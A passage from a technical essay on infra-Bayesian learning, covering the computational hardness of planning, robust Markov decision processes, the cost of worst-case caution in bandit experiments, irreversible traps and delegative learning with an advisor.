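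A reduction from MAX-CUT also shows that planning is hard when the actions form a ball and the outcomes form a simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative coordinates that sum to one. This case matters because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem is easy when the actions form a simplex and the outcomes form a ball, because the learner needs only the corners of the simplex and can run Exp3 on them. A simplex has one more corner than it has dimensions.

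Another change keeps both balls but lets the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the action. Kosoy's original framework, in which the IUCB algorithm has low regret, allows such equations. With them, the guaranteed reward can be a cubic function of the action, and anyone who can maximise it can determine whether a network contains a clique (a group of nodes all linked to each other) of a given size. Planning is therefore hard even when the adversary cannot change the expected reward, since the equations here allow exactly one mean outcome for each action.

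Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each hypothesis is a set U of k nodes out of n, and the learner acts by choosing k nodes. In each round an adversary marks some pairs of nodes, and the reward is the share of pairs within the learner's set that are marked. The hypothesis guarantees only that all the pairs in U are marked, so planning is easy because the best action is to choose U. Suppose the adversary takes a network that contains a clique of k nodes and marks every linked pair in every round. The outcomes are consistent with U being the clique, so the benchmark is 1 per round, and the learner earns 1 only if it chooses a clique. It sees the whole network after the first round and learns nothing new afterwards. With unlimited computing power, it could then find a clique and lose nothing from that point on. An efficient learner with low regret,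 however, would solve an NP-hard problem.

The MAX-CUT proofs depend on distinguishing rewards that get closer together as the network grows, so they do not rule out an efficient learner that stays 0.001 below the maximin value forever. The proofs also concern the hardest instances, which may differ from those that arise in practice. Kosoy and Pathak leave open which other hypothesis classes have efficient learners, and what a learner would need besides a fast planner.

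### Planning in robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process, nature picks the distribution of each next state from a credal set. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) use this model because the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which are often hard to estimate accurately. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, identified a property that keeps planning tractable and called it rectangularity. In its strictest form, nature can choose the distribution for each state and action independently of its choices for other states and actions.

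The planner can then work backwards. If it knows the worst-case value v(s′) of every possible next state s′, the worst-case value of the current state s is

v(s) = max over actions a of min over p in M(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)],

where M(s, a) is the credal set for that state and action, and γ is the discount factor. Each minimum involves one credal set at a time. If episodes have H steps, one backward pass through them is enough. If the process never ends, the planner starts with a guess for v and applies the formula repeatedly, and each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 passes if γ is 0.9, and about 6,900 if γ is 0.999.

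*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this works by treating nature as a decision-maker. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces its own decision process, in which it chooses a distribution in each state to minimise the agent's reward. Rectangularity lets nature make these choices independently across states, as an ordinary agent can with its actions, so the same algorithms apply.

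Without rectangularity, the backward calculation can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot visits two rooms and earns 1 in the first with probability p and 1 in the second with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown but the same in both. Its expected total is 1 whatever p is. The backward calculation uses the worst value of p for each room separately, 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and gives a total of 0.

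A correct calculation has to consider all the states together, which can be NP-hard even if the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting a proof from Joel Goh and co-authors, which uses the problem of finding a tour that visits every node of a network once and returns to the start. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along the links, and the agent earns 1 whenever it is at the start. The probabilities of moving into each node must also sum to one, which ties nature's choices together and keeps the average return time at or below the number of nodes, N. With discounting, the agent's reward is at least 1/(1 − γᴺ), and it equals that value only if every return takes exactly N steps. Nature can arrange this only if a tour exists, so computing the worst case would also show whether there is one.

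Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that finding the best policy is also NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities, and that this policy may have to depend on the whole history. If nature must choose the probabilities at the start and keep them, for example, the agent can use early transitions to work out which ones it chose.

Some rectangular problems are easier to solve than others. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) shows how to compute each update in little more than linear time for some common sets. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves that, for credal sets described by linear inequalities, an exact method runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, deciding whether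 the agent can guarantee a given reward is at least as hard as solving parity games, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), any uncertainty set that allows backward planning is equivalent to some rectangular set. But *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular, so saving data conflicts with saving computation.

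### The open problem for learning

Appel and Kosoy's robust processes are rectangular by definition, because each state and action has its own credal set and nature picks from it at every step. Given these sets and an efficient way to minimise over each one, their learner could plan in a single backward pass. But it has to learn the sets, and E2D's method for doing this is far too slow.

Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve regret of √T times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. They cite an algorithm that does so if the learner can see the opponent's actions. Its regret is about √(H³S³A³B³T), where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of actions of the learner and the opponent. They consider the assumption that the learner sees these actions unnatural for their purposes. For example, a household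 robot can see where people go, but not which probability distribution the opponent chose for their movements. Kosoy and Pathak suggest trying their own techniques on this open problem.

### Universal priors with a time limit

The universal prior is harder to compute than E2D, because no program can compute it, however long it runs. A computable version mixes only the programs of up to ℓ bits and stops each one after t steps per prediction. There are about 2^(ℓ+1) such programs, so a brute-force prediction takes up to 2^(ℓ+1) × t steps. AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, takes a similar number of steps. There are about a million programs of up to 19 bits and 2.5 × 10³⁰ of up to 100 bits. A computer that ran a trillion programs per second would need about 80 billion years to run the larger set for one prediction. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle programs only ten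 bits longer in the same time.

A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid this much computation in general. Cryptographic generators stretch a short secret key into a long stream of bits that looks random. Suppose a fast program of 2,000 bits, including the key, prints a million bits of such a stream. A time-bounded universal prior that includes this program has a total log loss of at most about 1,400 nats on the stream. If the generator is secure, no polynomial-time predictor can do noticeably better than guessing, which has a log loss of about 693,000 nats. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure, but much of modern cryptography assumes that some are.

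Kosoy and Pathak's learner uses a class that contains only linear constraints, so comparing its running time with this one is not a fair test of whether partial hypotheses need less computation. Bayesian learners can also be fast with narrow classes, as in linear regression, where the posterior has a formula. Ordinary probability models also count as partial hypotheses, so an infra-Bayesian learner whose class included every program of up to ℓ bits would face the same cryptographic obstacle and would also have to plan for the worst case.

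## How much does planning for the worst case cost?

Even with unlimited computing power, a learner that plans for the worst might turn down good opportunities to avoid disasters that would never have happened. On AXRP in 2021, Kosoy called infra-Bayesianism "sort of pessimistic", because the agent plans as if it were playing a zero-sum game in which nature gains whatever the agent loses. This suits a real zero-sum game, but most of the world is not trying to hurt the agent.

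### The objection

The case against maximin has four premises:

1. A worst-case guarantee holds only if the credal set contains the true distribution.
2. An agent that understands little of its world can be confident of this only if the set is wide.
3. A wide set includes, for every action, some distribution under which that action ends in disaster.
4. Maximin ranks actions by their worst distributions alone.

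When every action could lead to disaster, an agent that plans for the worst case picks the action with the mildest disaster, however good the alternatives usually are. If the disasters are all equally bad, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a credal set can limit the probability of a disaster. Suppose two actions normally have payoffs of 1 and 0.5, and the set allows each a probability of up to 0.01 of a disaster with a payoff of −1,000. Their worst-case expected payoffs are −9.01 and about −9.5, so the agent still takes the better action. It becomes indifferent only if the set allows disaster to be certain under both actions.

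The agent has a harder problem when it knows some actions better than others. Suppose it has tried one action 1,000 times and another 100 times, without a disaster. In Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, the upper limit on the probability of disaster is about 0.002 for the first action and 0.02 for the second. If a disaster reduces reward by 1,000, worst-case planning subtracts about 2 per round from the first action's value and about 20 from the second's. The agent therefore stays with the first action unless the second earns about 18 more per round, and so never collects the evidence that would lower the second action's limit. A Bayesian agent also avoids actions it thinks are dangerous, but a maximin agent can avoid an action merely because it is unfamiliar.

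### What learning recovers

The objection assumes that the agent holds one wide credal set forever. A learner can instead have many partial hypotheses, including a vacuous one that allows anything and others that are much sharper. If it has low regret against all of them, it is guaranteed about the highest maximin value of any true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy point out that the learner therefore takes advantage of environments that are not hostile. The class of hypotheses must be broad enough to contain a true one, but that hypothesis can be narrow.

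Consider again the agent that refused to try an unknown lever because a known one always paid 0.5. Suppose it now gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the unknown lever always pays 1, and 0.9 to the vacuous hypothesis about that lever. It considers pulling the unknown lever until the first failure and then going back. Over 1,000 rounds, this plan gains 500 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, the worst case is an immediate failure, which costs 0.5. The weighted average is

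0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 49.55,

so the agent tries the lever. Kosoy's IUCB algorithm is bolder still, because it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only about what that hypothesis leaves open.

Learning might also reduce how much an agent loses by planning for the worst case in games with other players. Suppose one option earns the agent 10 unless the other player makes a move that loses both of them 100, while a second option always earns 1. Plain maximin chooses the second option. Kosoy said on AXRP that she believed one could prove a better guarantee, that infra-Bayesian players converge to "rationalizable" strategies, the ones a player could choose while expecting the others to choose sensibly too. If the other player never has a good reason to make the harmful move, the agent could then count on the 10.

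These replies help only with regularities that some hypothesis in the class describes. Suppose lever 1 pays with probability 0.7 on weekdays and 0.3 at weekends, lever 2 always pays with probability 0.4, and each hypothesis gives only a fixed lower limit on each lever's probability of paying. The highest limits that hold every day are 0.3 and 0.4, so the learner's guarantee is 0.4 per round. Someone who knew the timetable would average 0.61. Over many rounds, Exp3 does nearly as well as the best single lever, so it would get close to lever 1's average of 0.59 without any hypothesis about weekdays.

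The agent also needs enough rounds to benefit from what it learns. With n rounds left, the plan to try the unknown lever is worth 0.05n − 0.45 more than staying with the known one, so the agent tries it only if it has at least 10 rounds. With only one round, it values the unknown lever at 0.1 and the known one at 0.5. A Bayesian who replaced the vacuous hypothesis with an even chance of a payout would value the unknown lever at 0.55 and pull it. A regret bound can't be used to answer the over-caution objection for a single high-stakes choice, because the agent has no later rounds in which to use what it learns.

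### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that stores infradistributions, updates them and chooses by worst-case value. As a check, they gave it a single a-measure built from the same hypotheses as a Bayesian program. The two programs made identical choices in four problems with two levers.

In Aryal and colleagues' first test of worst-case planning, an unknown mechanism sets each lever's probability of paying 1 every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for lever 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, even if lever 1 keeps paying more often, because 0.4 is the better worst case. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since the mechanism might be making lever 1 look attractive in order to exploit the agent later.

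Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent that is certain of 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2 pulls lever 1. If the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per round relative to the better lever. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls lever 2 and loses at most 0.3 per round, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also pull lever 2, because its average probability is 0.6, against 0.5 for lever 1. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore does better in this test because the Bayesian agents it is compared with have extreme priors.

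An agent can switch levers and still have nearly the same worst-case guarantee as the infra-Bayesian agent, which never switches. With two levers and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's expected reward is at most 167 below that of the better lever, even if the mechanism is hostile. Since lever 2 earns at least 4,000 on average, Exp3 earns at least 3,833. If the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, Exp3 earns at least 6,833, while the infra-Bayesian agent earns 4,000. The agent in the experiment could not learn because its only hypothesis was the full set of intervals. An infra-Bayesian learner whose class included "lever 1 pays with probability at least 0.65" could learn to use lever 1.

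Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains 1, and an opaque box contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent chose accordingly. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Kosoy described on AXRP how pessimism could help an agent without this knowledge. Under the agent's hypothesis, the predictor can do anything, but the agent gets infinite reward if a prediction is false. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if every prediction will be correct.

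### The price of caution in the trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues' trap bandit experiment measures both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The published figures fit a chance of 1 in 100 and runs of 100 pulls. With those values, the 0.7 lever yields an average of 9.6 less per pull than the 0.3 lever in a risky world, and 0.4 more in a safe one.

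All the agents start with equal prior weights on the two arrangements of the levers. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky worlds in a Knightian mixture, which gives them no weights. Aryal and colleagues tested greedy Bayesian agents, which always take the action with the highest expected reward, and others that use Thompson sampling.

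| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
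| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior and far better than one with a bad prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian, because it pulls the worse lever in 99 of 100 rounds. It has no weights that could shift towards "safe", and it avoids the lever that would provide the evidence.

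Every agent in this experiment had the true world among its hypotheses. The Bayesian agents that failed gave the risky worlds too little weight, which Aryal and colleagues describe as a misspecified prior. That is a different problem from having no true hypothesis, so the experiment doesn't test whether infra-Bayesian agents cope better in that case.

Nor does a Bayesian need an accurate prior to be cautious here. Once an agent knows which lever pays more often, and if it gives a risky world probability r, the expected advantage of that lever over the other on the next pull is

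0.4(1 − r) − 9.6r = 0.4 − 10r.

This is negative if r is above 0.04, so a Bayesian who thought a risky world only 5 per cent likely would also start out avoiding the dangerous lever. The maximin agent avoids it however small the probability is, as long as its set includes a risky world.

The short runs also favour caution. An agent that knows which lever pays more often could experiment by pulling it until the first catastrophe, then switching for good. In a risky world it would make 100 such pulls on average before switching, and lose about 960. In a safe world it would lose nothing. The cautious agent loses 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so its loss reaches 960 after 2,400 pulls and 40,000 after 100,000. Experimenting therefore has the lower worst-case regret in long runs. Maximin over total reward still rules it out, because experimenting always earns less than caution in a risky world.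 Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear in the number of rounds, and that their program handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes.

### Traps

An agent that loses 1,000 in the trap bandit can apply what it learned to later rounds, which is not possible after an irreversible mistake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly with time.

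Her example has two actions, a and b. In the first environment, the agent earns 1 per round for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it earns 0 from then on, whatever it does. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

Suppose the agent takes action a first with probability p. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in one of the environments the agent loses, on average, at least about half the available reward. That is about 500 over 1,000 rounds and about 500,000 over a million. The first action reveals which environment the agent is in, but in the worse environment the agent is already trapped at least half the time. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the agent has no evidence when it chooses its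 first action.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar example, which it credits to Hutter (2005), and concludes that an agent must be able to recover from its mistakes to achieve sublinear regret. Regret also depends on how long recovery takes. In an ordinary Markov decision process with S states and A actions, every learner has regret of at least order √(SAdm) over m steps in some environment, where the diameter d is the expected number of steps needed to get between the hardest pair of states. With 10 states, 5 actions and a million steps, √(SAdm) is about 22,000 if d is 10 and 220,000 if d is 1,000. If there is a trap, the agent can never get back, so d is infinite.

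According to Kosoy, most theorists avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or redefine regret so that the benchmark for each episode is the best policy from the state the learner has already reached. Under that definition, a learner that has ruined its prospects has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to have low regret of this kind in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot if no simulator is accurate enough to train it.

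### What the frameworks do about traps

Both environments in Kosoy's example can belong to the agent's hypothesis class, so realizability does not help. A universal prior includes both, and an agent that uses it takes whichever first action has the higher expected value under that prior. If the prior gives too much weight to environments where unfamiliar actions are dangerous, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does, the agent may avoid harmless actions forever. A Bayesian agent does as well as possible on average according to its own prior, but it can still lose everything in the true environment.

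The robust Bayesian methods change how strongly data affect beliefs, so they cannot help with a choice the agent must make before it has any data.

Regret against a comparison class has a similar limitation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. In the standard online model, actions have no permanent effect on the environment. A learner can therefore have low regret and still do lasting harm, as did the learner that always defected against tit-for-tat.

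Credal sets can protect an agent from traps. If the agent's set includes the possibility that an action leads to a trap, and another action has a better worst case, maximin avoids the first action without having to learn from experience. But the agent also avoids every harmless action about which it knows equally little. In Kosoy's example, both actions have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent can do no better than toss a coin. This guarantees half the reward on average, provided the environment was fixed before the toss.

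Lowering the benchmark can hide the problem in the infra-Bayesian framework. If the two environments are separate hypotheses, the class is not learnable. If the modeller merges them into one partial hypothesis, that one of the two actions is a trap, without specifying which, the maximin value is half the full reward. An agent that tosses a coin then has zero regret, although it still falls into the trap with probability one half. Appel and Kosoy's results for robust Markov decision processes rely on episodes, so the effects of a bad action last only until the episode ends.

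IUCB is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. This optimism overcomes excessive caution when mistakes are recoverable, but it is dangerous when they are not. An agent that always tests the hypothesis under which it could do best will enter a trap if the best policy under that hypothesis leads into one.

### Asking for help

An agent can avoid traps with help from someone who knows where the traps are. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose the next action and observe the choice. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability ε. The advisor can otherwise be poor. If all actions are safe, for instance, an advisor who chooses at random meets both assumptions, so an agent that always delegated could still have high regret.

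Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The agent uses Thompson sampling and discards a hypothesis once its posterior probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

In the example with two actions, suppose the advisor always takes the safe one. The agent draws the first environment and plans to take action a. In the second environment the advisor would never take a, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the second environment, and the agent can take a by itself from then on.

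Kosoy measures time by the horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If we ignore the other factors, her bound on regret grows like h^(3/4) and the number of delegations like h^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, that gives a regret of one million, which is 1 per cent of the maximum reward, and 100 delegations. The other factors can be large. With 10 hypotheses, 5 actions and an advisor who takes the best action at least a tenth of the time, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 35 million steps, even if recoverable mistakes lose no reward and the unspecified constant is 1.

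This result assumes that the true environment and the advisor's true policy together match one of finitely many hypotheses, which is the assumption that the other frameworks are meant to weaken. If they match none, the agent may wrongly conclude that an action is safe because the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent has left.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a no-regret guarantee for an agent with a mentor in "multichain" Markov decision processes, where an action can permanently cut the agent off from some states. The proof separately bounds the regret due to the states the agent reaches and the regret due to the actions it takes there. The theorem applies only to policy classes of limited complexity, as measured by either the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.
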